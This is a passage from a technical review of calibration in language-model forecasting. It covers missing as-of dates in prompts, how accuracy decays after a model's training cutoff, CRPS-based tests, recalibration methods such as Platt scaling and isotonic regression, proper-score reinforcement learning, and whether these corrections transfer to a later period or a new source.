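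A fixed deadline in the question, such as 1 April 2027, partly solves this, because the model can count from its last information to the deadline without today's date. But today's date can also be evidence. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening during the year, spread evenly as in the example under live tests. If the question is still open on 1 December, the chance that the event happens by the 31st is only about 3%, but a model that answers as if it were January will give 30%.

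Leaving the as-of date out of a prompt can make forecasts too bold or too cautious, depending on the question. Li and colleagues left it out of their Polymarket prompts, as did Yuan and colleagues in the prompts for their benchmark FOReCAst. Some of the miscalibration in such tests may come from the missing date rather than from poor judgement.

Supplying a date helps only if the model has learned to use it. Ordinary pretraining gives a model few reliable dates, so it may not have learned how old its facts are.

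### Training models with dates

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, tried adding dates to the training text. They further trained T5, an older Google model that fills gaps in text, on news from 2010 to 2018. One version saw a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage, and another saw the same articles without dates. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year.

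The version without dates often gave the most prominent answer from the whole period. When asked who headed the British government in 2011, it named Theresa May, who took office in 2016. It also named Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, while the dated version correctly named Jerome Powell. A model that mixes up facts from a nine-year period can't be expected to estimate how much has changed since its cutoff.

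Dhingra and colleagues then measured perplexity, where lower is better, on the gaps in news from the training years and from 2019–20:

| Training | 2010–18 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Year prefix | 11.33 | 13.58 |
| Separate model for each year | 13.62 | 23.30 |

The 2019–20 test used the 2018 model from the yearly set. Perplexity rose by 23% without dates and by 20% with them, so the dates helped a little. The later test period didn't fall entirely after the training data, because the original T5 had trained on web text collected in April 2019. No version could predict which facts would change. On 50,310 gap-filling queries about facts such as jobs, teams and offices, the dated version did better in later years only because it more often retained the facts that had stayed the same.

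Because perplexity mixes calibration with discrimination, two further experiments bear more directly on how confidence should fall.

In one experiment, Dhingra and colleagues took the queries that each model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year in the prompt to each year from 2019 to 2029, and tracked the likelihood of the old answer. It fell for every model, and in the dated version it fell faster for facts that had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020 than for those that hadn't. That is the right direction, but they didn't check whether the rate of decline was right. One way to check is to use the office-holder example. If 20% of office-holders leave per year of service, the natural logarithm of the probability should fall by about 0.2 for every year added to the prompt. The model is underconfident if it falls faster than that and overconfident if it falls more slowly.

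For the other experiment, they wrote 86 queries about the location of something in a future year. The answer was always a large US city or a country. Some locations change often (the NBA All-Star Game), some rarely (an athlete's home city) and some practically never (the Space Needle). They measured *entropy*, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. An earlier T5 model, which hadn't trained on the news articles, had the same low entropy for every year and every kind of query. The dated version was most uncertain about the locations that change often, and this uncertainty grew for later years. For years after 2022, however, it also became less certain about landmarks, which practically never move.

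Dhingra and colleagues call this improved calibration, but they judged it against human intuition about what tends to change. They say they didn't expect correct answers. Most of those years have passed, so researchers could score the same queries against what happened.

### A decline in Daily Oracle, but no trend in FOReCAst

Two forecasting benchmarks seem to disagree about whether models get worse with distance.

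Dai and colleagues tested eight models on Daily Oracle, the news-based test described earlier, using questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy without search fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-choice questions. Yuan and colleagues tested older and mostly smaller models on Metaculus questions and found no clear trend with distance from the cutoff.

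Much of the period Daily Oracle covers comes before the models' cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a cutoff of April 2024, so most of its fall on yes-or-no questions, from 81% in 2020 to 64% in 2024, reflects weaker memory of recent news. Only questions about the last eight months required forecasts. FOReCAst's comparison begins after the cutoff, so its results can't be explained by weaker memory of outcomes.

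Dai and colleagues report that accuracy falls faster after the cutoff in many models, but the pattern is uneven. They list cutoffs for five of the eight models, which allows ten comparisons across the two question formats. Accuracy fell faster per year after the cutoff in six of the ten. GPT-4's accuracy on four-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after. On yes-or-no questions, its decline slowed from about 6% a year to 2%.

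The models in FOReCAst may also have had little useful information to begin with. GPT-2 XL, with a cutoff in December 2017, correctly answered 67% of the questions from after that date and 71% of those from after December 2023. Always answering "no" would do about as well on many sets of questions from forecasting platforms. If a model's forecasts barely depend on what it knows about the world, the variance of *p* starts near zero and can't fall much further with distance from the cutoff. The sample was also small, with apparently only 145 yes-or-no questions from after December 2023, which gives the 71% figure a standard error of about four points.

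Dai and colleagues' own work supports the idea that question type matters. When they ran a similar test on questions from forecasting platforms, they found no clear trend either. They attribute this to poor questions, a changing mix of topics and thin coverage of the early years. Before October 2022 the filtered set averaged 26 questions a month, so the standard error of a single month's accuracy was about ten points. Noise that large could easily hide a decline like the one in Daily Oracle. News-based questions have flaws too, and they may exaggerate the decline by depending more on recent detail than platform questions do.

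Growing uncertainty about the future is only part of the reason accuracy falls over time on Daily Oracle. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article that contained the answer, accuracy still fell over time for most of them. The researchers attribute this to outdated internal representations, such as unfamiliarity with newer names and terms. Whatever the cause, errors made with the answer in hand reflect trouble reading the article rather than trouble predicting events.

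Another of their experiments partly separates staleness from horizon. They let the models retrieve up to five news articles from before a chosen date. When that date was always the day before resolution, the horizon stayed at one day while the model's training grew staler, and accuracy still declined. When they kept the date fixed instead, accuracy dropped soon after that date because the horizon was growing. Fresher news clearly helped Mixtral-8x7B, but five articles can't replace years of missing background.

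None of this measures calibration. Dai and colleagues recorded answers without probabilities, and as the table of calibrated forecasts above shows, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's accuracy also falls as information runs out. They even counted refusals as wrong. Mixtral refused up to 28% of the yes-or-no questions, and more often on later events, which might be a sensible response to knowing less. (The decline remained when they left refusals out.)

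FOReCAst scores a model's probabilities against the human crowd's final forecast instead of the outcome. That crowd had read the news until just before resolution, so its confidence is no guide to how sure a model with old information should be. When the crowd was certain and right, the target is 0.73. A model that gives the right answer with 90% confidence then receives a penalty of 0.029, while one that gives it with 60% confidence receives a penalty of 0.017. A model could therefore score better if having less information made it less confident.

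The benchmark's questions about dates can't show much of a trend either. Their error score runs from 0 to 1, and an answer that is off by 100 days already scores 0.99, almost the same as one that is off by four years.

### Growth that stops: Merrill, Lee and Karger

Yes-or-no questions are an imprecise way to study how uncertainty grows with the horizon. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, instead asked models for five *quantiles* of a future number, called p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. If a model's p90 for next month's measles cases is 2,000, it gives a 90% chance that there will be no more than 2,000. For a calibrated model, the outcome falls at or below p90 on 90% of questions.

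They scored the forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It treats the forecast as an answer to every possible threshold question ("more than 100 cases?", "more than 101?") and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *y* is the outcome, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and 1[*z* ≥ *y*] equals 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

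Their main source of questions was Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival empires. They froze each game at some turn, gave the model a report on the game, and asked it to forecast the later values of six quantities, such as a civilization's treasury, population or number of cities. They then checked whether models with higher scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability made better forecasts. A positive correlation below means that more capable models did better.

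| Series | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Strategy games, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy games, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
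| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 |

The more capable models forecast the games better over a short horizon but worse over the longest one. The 95% interval for the estimate of −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so the reversal in the games is only just distinguishable from zero. But the reversal also appeared for measles, and the sign stayed negative when Merrill and colleagues kept only one model from each release family.

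The simulated epidemics were meant to find the cause. In each of 50 series, infections grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts transmission, after which they peak and fall. The models received the first 60 days of numbers, with no indication of what they represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models detected the exponential growth and extrapolated it more strongly. Their p90 rose steeply while their p10 hardly moved, so their p90 was far too high when infections fell.

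On a control series that grew linearly and then dropped, the more capable models did better, as they usually do. One appendix describes this result as null and another gives +0.52, but no version shows the more capable models doing worse. A drop alone therefore isn't enough to produce the reversal. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the reversal requires faster-than-linear growth followed by a break, though they didn't test fast growth that continues.

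#### Base and tuned Llama models

They also compared Meta's Llama-3.1 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after tuning. This comes closer than the FOReCAst comparison to a clean test of what tuning does to forecasts, because every version continued the same 100 epidemic series under identical settings. The researchers sampled ten continuations of each series and computed the CRPS. At 210 days:

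| Model | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, tuned | Series where tuning made it over ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger model size and tuning each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worst. At 16 days, tuning did not increase the error tenfold in any series. On straight-line growth, size and tuning made little difference even at 210 days, but this control had no crash, so it can't separate the effect of the growth from the effect of the crash.

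The experiment doesn't establish that the base models were calibrated, since it reports a score rather than how often outcomes fell within the forecast range. The sampling settings also favoured likely tokens, which narrows the range of continuations. And continuing a list of numbers is a different task from answering a question about an election. Still, the results don't support the expectation that tuning makes forecasts more cautious.

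#### Why yes-or-no scores miss it

Two forecasters might agree that there is an 80% chance of 100 measles cases this season and a 20% chance of an outbreak. One thinks an outbreak would mean 1,000 cases, and the other thinks it would mean 10,000. Both therefore give a 20% chance of more than 500 cases. If there are 100 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.04 for that forecast.

CRPS distinguishes the two forecasts, while questions about 500 cases would not, however many were asked. Each forecast puts 20% too much probability above every threshold from 100 up to the outbreak size it includes. The penalty is 0.2² × 900 = 36 for one and 0.2² × 9,900 = 396 for the other. If real outbreaks do involve 1,000 cases and happen in a fifth of seasons, the average penalties over many seasons are 144 and 504.

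The same thing happened in the data when Merrill and colleagues turned the game forecasts into yes-or-no ones, with one threshold for each quantity. The correlation with capability was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for CRPS on the same forecasts. They suggest testing Brier scores at high thresholds as an alternative to CRPS, but the thresholds would have to be very high. On measles they tried nine thresholds, the highest of which only a tenth of outcomes exceeded, and more capable models did better at every one.

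#### A worse score isn't always worse calibration

The appendix to Merrill and colleagues' paper includes two cases in which the models' typical p90 was far too low. Outcomes fell below the p90 only 61% of the time on average for the four quantities prone to decline at the longest horizon in the games, and only 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead. More capable models set a higher p90, which brought the share closer to 90% (the correlation with capability was about +0.5 in both cases). These results complicate the paper's description of its finding as miscalibration of the upper tail.

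The more capable models were better calibrated at the top of the range. They scored worse on CRPS because their misses were enormous when growth stopped early, and CRPS depends on the size of a miss, while a calibration check measures only how often misses happen. Someone planning hospital beds would care about both. However, this paper does not show that calibration gets worse as models improve.

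Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the correlation for COVID-19, to +0.39, but changed nothing for hyperinflation. The COVID-19 improvement is hard to interpret because the prompt named the country and the start date, and a capable model may remember the pandemic.

All of these series are simulated or historical, and none involves a real event after a model's cutoff. The models received the data up to the as-of date, so the experiments varied the forecast horizon but did not test the effect of staleness.

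### A test that varies both

Researchers could separate the two by forecasting from several as-of dates at several horizons. For a model with a cutoff at the end of March 2025, the resolution dates might be:

| As-of date | One month ahead | Six months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | May 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| End of October 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
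| End of April 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |

Horizon grows from left to right and staleness from top to bottom. The questions should follow fixed templates, such as whether a given statistic will be higher on the resolution date than on an earlier date, so that their style and subject stay the same. Each question should settle only on its resolution date, to avoid the bias from early settlement.

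April 2026 appears twice, once with one month of staleness and a 12-month horizon, and once with seven months of staleness and a six-month horizon. A model without search has the same information in both cases. If the wording reveals nothing about the intervening months, the model's forecasts should be the same, and any difference would come from how it uses the as-of date.

Each question should be put to the model in three versions: without today's date, with the date, and with the date plus a line of current information, such as the statistic's latest value. Comparing the first two versions would measure how much not knowing the date harms the model's forecasts. The added line supplies most of what the model has missed on that question since its cutoff, but it doesn't shorten the time between the forecast and the outcome.

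The events also change down each column, and 2026 may be harder to predict than 2025. To check for this, researchers would need to put the same questions to models with different cutoffs. Ideally these would be copies of one model trained on text that ends at different dates, because commercial models with different cutoffs also differ in ability.

For every cell, the study should report the base rate, the variance of the forecasts and the calibration term. If the variance falls with distance while the calibration term stays near zero, the model is adjusting correctly, even if its Brier score worsens. If the variance does not change and the calibration term grows, the model is as confident as before even though it has less relevant information.

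ForecastBench's dataset questions already cover several horizons from each as-of date. Keeping the same models in the baseline rounds for a year or more, instead of replacing them with newer ones, would also vary the time between a model's training cutoff and the as-of date.

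## Training and recalibration experiments

A model that keeps answering 90% after its information has become outdated is consistently overconfident. Because the error is consistent, researchers can correct it, either by adjusting the model's probabilities afterwards or by training the model on questions whose outcomes are already known. Adjusting the probabilities corrects only calibration, while training can also teach the model to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

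### Rescaling finished forecasts

*Platt scaling* fits two constants, *A* and *B*, to a set of old forecasts and their outcomes, and replaces each new forecast *p* with

*p*′ = σ(*A* × ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *B*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

The fitting procedure finds the constants that give the best log score on the old questions. An *A* below 1 moves forecasts towards 50% and an *A* above 1 moves them away from it, while *B* shifts them all towards "yes" or "no". Multiplying the log odds by √3, as AIA Forecaster does, is the special case with *A* = √3 and *B* = 0.

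Suppose events that a model put at 90% happened 75% of the time, and events it put at 10% happened 25% of the time. The log odds of 0.9 are ln 9 = 2.20 and those of 0.75 are ln 3 = 1.10, so *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 0. A new forecast of 0.9 becomes σ(0.5 × 2.20) = σ(1.10) = 0.75.

If each group holds half of the questions, the correction lowers Murphy's calibration term from 0.0225 to zero and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. The discrimination term stays at 0.0625 because the correction moves every event in the 90% group to 75%, without separating the quarter that won't happen from the rest.

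*Isotonic regression* doesn't assume a formula and can fit any curve that never slopes downward. Suppose three equal groups of events, forecast at 60%, 70% and 80%, happened 50%, 70% and 60% of the time. The observed rate falls between the last two groups, so the method merges them and assigns 65% to both. Isotonic regression can fit irregular patterns of error, but with little data it also fits noise.

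*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* tests both methods on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, leaving out sport, weather and cryptocurrency. The 1,614 test questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the cutoffs of all the models, and the data for fitting came from earlier questions. For Claude Sonnet 4:

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.723 |
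| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 | 0.724 |

The *AUC* measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't (0.5 is guessing). Adjusting Claude's forecasts with two constants removed about two thirds of its calibration error without changing the ranking of events.

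The study's version of Platt scaling uses *p* itself in the formula instead of its log odds. Fitted to the example above, it can only produce probabilities between 20% and 80%. A forecast of 99% becomes 79%, compared with 91% under the log-odds version. It also changes forecasts that are already well calibrated, because no choice of *A* and *B* returns every *p* unchanged. That may be why it raised the ECE of one model that was already fairly well calibrated from 0.046 to 0.061.

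### Why the reward must be a proper score

Rescaling needs a separate step after every forecast, but reinforcement learning can build the correction into the model if the expected reward is highest when the model reports the probability it believes. The table gives the expected reward for several forecasts of an event that has a 70% chance of happening.

| Stated probability | Right or wrong | 1 − Brier score | Log score without the minus sign |
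|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.780 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.790 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.750 | −0.765 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.706 | −1.389 |

A reward for being on the right side of 50% is the same for forecasts of 60% and 99%, so it doesn't train a model to choose between them. A strictly proper score gives the highest expected reward when the forecast equals the true probability, so the best forecast for an event with a 70% chance is 70%. For the log score, with forecast *p* and true probability *q*, the expected reward is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*.

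A proper reward can still fail because of how the training algorithm uses it. GRPO, described in the section on base and tuned models, reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Suppose it samples forecasts of 70% and 90% for an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Under the log score, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher if the event happens, and the 70% forecast scores 1.10 higher if it doesn't. On average the 70% forecast scores higher, because 0.3 × 1.10 is more than 0.7 × 0.25.

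But the original GRPO recipe also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. With two samples, the better-scoring forecast then gets the same advantage however large the gap in scores, so a forecast of 90% is favored because it scores better 70% of the time. The division turns a proper score back into something like a right-or-wrong reward, so a paper that reports training on a proper score should also report whether it used this division.

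### Training on settled questions

An early example of this work came in 2024, when Danny Halawi and colleagues, whose question set is discussed under retrospective tests, fine-tuned GPT-4 on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd's.

Selecting examples this way carries a risk for calibration, because the selection uses the outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the crowd says 70%, and a model's forecasts are half 50% and half 90%. When the event happens, the 90% forecasts beat the crowd. When it doesn't, the 50% forecasts do. The selected forecasts therefore average 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, so a model that imitates them becomes too bold. (Discarding forecasts that stray far from the crowd's would limit the damage.)

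Later projects reward the model's own forecasts by their outcomes. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained Future-as-a-Label-32B from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using the log score on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news up to January 2025. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B from the smaller Qwen3-8B, mostly on their open-ended news questions, with a reward that combines accuracy and the Brier score. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* compares both with the models they started from:

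| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.158 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-32B with isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.662 |
| Future-as-a-Label-32B | 0.046 | 0.137 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-8B with isotonic regression | 0.054 | 0.141 | 0.638 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.663 |

Reinforcement learning improved both calibration and discrimination, but the improvement in discrimination was small. Untrained models recalibrated with isotonic regression matched or beat the trained models on Brier score. On this test, fitting a simple curve to the untrained models' probabilities could therefore have achieved most of what reinforcement learning did.

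*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) reports larger gains on a narrower task. The model reads recent news and estimates whether an index of supply disruption for a country or product will jump next month. A jump is a rise of more than one standard deviation of past monthly changes. For furniture in October 2025, the index stood at 0.53 and had to rise by at least 0.35 to count as a jump.

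They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the log score on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, and tested it on 452 questions from the next four months:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Jumps among its top tenth of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.053 | 0.079 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.174 | 0.143 | 13% |
| Base rate from the training period | – | 0.095 | – |

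The drop in ECE is 70%. (The paper also gives it as nearly 80% in one place, which its own figures contradict.)

The missing ECE for the base-rate forecast works out to 0.045, slightly better than the trained model's, because the forecast gave every question 14.9% and 10.4% of the events happened. A constant forecast would also achieve about three quarters of the model's improvement in Brier score from 0.143 to 0.079. Much of what the model learned was therefore that jumps are rare. Its written reasoning is consistent with this, since the share of answers that start from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%.

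The rest of the improvement is in discrimination, and it appears to be real. About 16 of the trained model's 46 highest forecasts were followed by a jump, compared with four of GPT-5's, fewer than would be expected from picking at random. The test covers only four months, with one question a month for each of 113 countries and products (452 in total), and a single trade dispute could move many of them together. The news also came from a search restricted by date, which carries the risks described in the section on search.

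### Ranking well without beating the base rate

More recent models can have the same problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one kind of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the models received up to 16 results from related experiments and had to state the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis.

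They ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too low, not that they were too close to 50%. The test set is probably a large part of the reason. It is balanced so that half of the hypotheses are true, whereas a biologist would expect most drugs to leave most genes alone, so a starting estimate that is sensible in a laboratory is too low for this test. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their ranking of the hypotheses.

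The models also overreacted to individual results, even though their probabilities were too low overall. When a calibrated model raises the odds of a hypothesis tenfold after reading a result, such hypotheses should be true at ten times the odds of comparable ones whose odds the evidence left unchanged. For these models, the odds of being true increased by less than their updates implied.

The researchers then used proper scores to train an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 96,000 hypotheses. A version trained on the log score to output a number directly, instead of writing it, reached an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. Versions trained by reinforcement learning on the Brier score had a lower calibration error (0.032 against 0.066), on a measure that resembles ECE but needs no bins. Platt scaling, which doesn't change the ranking, came close to the trained models on calibration.

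The hypotheses come from published datasets, and none of the five rules used to build the test concerns dates, so the models' training data may include some of the results. If the two commercial models had memorized many of these results, it improved their scores only a little. The study is good evidence about how models turn evidence into probabilities. It is weaker evidence about predicting events that haven't happened, because it doesn't test forecasts after the training cutoff.

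### A calibrator that reads the question

Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 90% forecast, whether the question is about an election or a product launch. The main proposal in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* is the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, a small language model that takes the question and another model's forecast as input and produces a corrected forecast. Because the correction depends on the question, it can change the ranking of forecasts as well as their scale.

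The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. In the simplest version, this is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, whose mean, α / (α + β), is the corrected forecast. A wider distribution indicates more uncertainty about that forecast.

The calibrator can't learn how wide its distribution should be from outcomes alone. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) have standard deviations of about 7 and 20 percentage points, but both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same log score as each other whether or not the event happens. The researchers therefore also train the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts. For Metaculus, they use the forecasts of many people. For Polymarket, they use the range of prices over a market's life, which reflects changes in traders' views more than disagreement among them.

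The calibrator lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE from 0.104 to 0.027 and raised its AUC from 0.723 to 0.742. Adding the human forecasts improved discrimination for all four models in the main comparison, but improved ECE for only two.

In a check that complicates the study's result, the small model was given only the question, with no initial forecast, and had a Brier score of 0.140, better than the 0.146 for Claude's stated forecasts. With one billion parameters, the model is more likely to have learned which kinds of question on these platforms tend to resolve "yes" than to understand world affairs better than Claude. Using this knowledge of the platforms to forecast is legitimate.

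### Confidence read from inside the model

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* leaves the model unchanged and uses probes to estimate whether the model's answer to an open-ended forecasting question will turn out to be right.

The main experiment used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. Answers it gave with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. On two general models from the GLM family, using the probe reduced this error from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

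The comparison slightly favors the probe, because the researchers fitted it to thousands of outcomes but did not adjust the forecasting model's stated confidence. On Eternis-Forecaster the two had nearly the same AUC (0.756 and 0.758), so rescaling the stated confidence might have closed the gap. A separate experiment on mathematics problems did include rescaling. For a model already trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled confidence had an ECE of 0.125 and the probe had an ECE of 0.143. The evidence for probes is stronger on GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUC of 0.783 against 0.691), an improvement that rescaling could not produce.

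Some internal signals are poorly calibrated. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* measured the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" after the model had reasoned, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.265 for Llama-3.3-70B, more than twice that of its written forecasts. By that point, the model's reasoning has usually settled on one answer.

Reasoning may contribute less to the forecast than it appears to. The researchers made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. Its average confidence on each question correlated strongly with its average confidence after full reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). It gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Igoe and colleagues' trained model did slightly better when it answered without reasoning.

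If the confidence is mostly set before the reasoning starts, reading the reasoning is a poor way to check that confidence. The researchers removed news articles one at a time from Eternis-Forecaster 8B's prompt. In 23% of the cases where removing an article clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning did not change beyond ordinary variation.

### Corrections on a new period or a new source

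All of these methods learn from the past, so it is important to test them on questions from a later time or a different source. *CHAIN* adds a test across eight datasets. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combines model forecasts with market, crowd and statistical forecasts, and rescales the result using only questions that had settled by each forecast date.

| Study | Tested on a later period | Tested on a new source or topic |
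|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Yes, the next four months | No, the same countries and products |
| *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* | Yes, August 2025 onwards | Yes, questions from Kalshi |
| Igoe and colleagues | No date rule | Yes, an unseen area of biology |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Yes | Yes, sport and Al Jazeera news |
| *CHAIN* | No separate test | Yes, four held-out datasets |
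| Tiwari and colleagues | Yes, from 26 February 2026 | No |

Calibration worsens most when the test questions come from a different source than the data used for training or fitting. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, Platt scaling fitted to the other platforms raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Future-as-a-Label-32B had an ECE of 0.159 and a lower AUC than the untrained model. OpenForecaster-8B kept some of its advantage over Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of 0.093 against 0.116. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator had the lowest ECE, about 0.06 for both Qwen models.

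A different base rate can produce this kind of failure. Suppose 20% of the old questions resolved "yes" and 40% of the new ones do. If the evidence on each question is equally informative in both sets, the correct odds for a new question are (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8) = 2.67 times what they would have been in the old set. A forecast that was correctly rescaled to 20% for the old questions should be 40% for the new ones.

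*CHAIN* contains a striking case. The table gives ECE averaged over three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3:

| Forecasts | Four main datasets | Four held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.182 | 0.153 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.156 | 0.092 |
| Platt scaling | 0.238 | 0.318 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.265 | 0.306 |
| CHAIN | 0.101 | 0.069 |

After Platt scaling, all three models had the same accuracy on the held-out Kalshi questions, 39.8%. About 40% of the questions in Nel's Kalshi set resolve "yes", so the rescaling had apparently pushed every forecast above 50%. The constants must have come from data in which "yes" was much more common. Temperature scaling has no intercept *B*, so it can't move a forecast across 50%, which probably explains why it helped while the more flexible methods did harm.

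Platt scaling and isotonic regression also made forecasts worse on the main datasets, so a change of source can't be the whole explanation. A stricter refit, which excluded each question from the data used to correct its own forecast, lowered Platt scaling's average over all eight datasets to 0.202, still worse than the 0.168 for the stated forecasts.

CHAIN's own method adjusts the evidence before producing a final probability. It extracts causal links from documents and discounts old evidence more heavily the more remote its causal link to the event. A 100-day-old report of a direct cause keeps its full weight, while one about a remote cause can fall to a tenth. The method also drops causal chains that largely repeat one another, so that repeated reports of one fact don't count as separate evidence, and then blends the result with the model's estimate. It had the lowest average ECE, but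 each dataset has only 128 test questions, for which chance alone could produce an ECE of about 0.08. On the held-out datasets with DeepSeek-V3, temperature scaling did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.066 against 0.058 for CHAIN's method.

Igoe and colleagues report that calibration carried over to an unseen area of biology, while discrimination largely didn't. However, half of the hypotheses in each of the three areas are true by design, so calibration may have carried over mainly because the predictions still averaged 50%. Predictions with that average would be miscalibrated in a field where 5% of hypotheses are true.

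The other main objection is that training a model on a period teaches it what happened then. A model rewarded for its forecasts about 2024 learns who won that year's elections, much as if its cutoff had moved forward. The supply-chain study and the evaluations of the two Qwen-based forecasters all address this by testing on a later period than the one used for training.

Testing on a later period doesn't correct miscalibration learned in training, though. Under a proper scoring rule, honest probabilities score best on average over the ways events could have gone, but only one of those ways actually happens. In the earlier election example, an honest forecaster gave 100 events a 50% probability each, and a gambler gave each 90%. If candidate A wins, the gambler's forecasts earn the higher reward on nearly every question, so training makes the model more like the gambler. Adding more questions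 about the same election would strengthen this effect. The remedy is training data from many separate periods, but such data is scarce.

Memorized outcomes can have a similar effect. Many of the supply-chain training questions predate the end of gpt-oss-120b's training data. If the model has memorized some of the outcomes, the reward favours high confidence on those questions, and the model may stay highly confident on later questions whose outcomes it has not seen. This is probably a minor problem for monthly furniture indices, which are obscure, but it would be serious for elections or wars.

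Tiwari and colleagues guard against hindsight by never refitting an old forecast with later data. Over 4,974 questions up to the end of 2025, their combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.0732, better than the 0.0757 of the rescaled outside forecasts. On 1,173 later questions the improvement was about the same size, 0.0023, but its 95% interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero. The safeguard also means rescaling on only the questions settled so far, which can bring back the early-settlement bias described under live tests.
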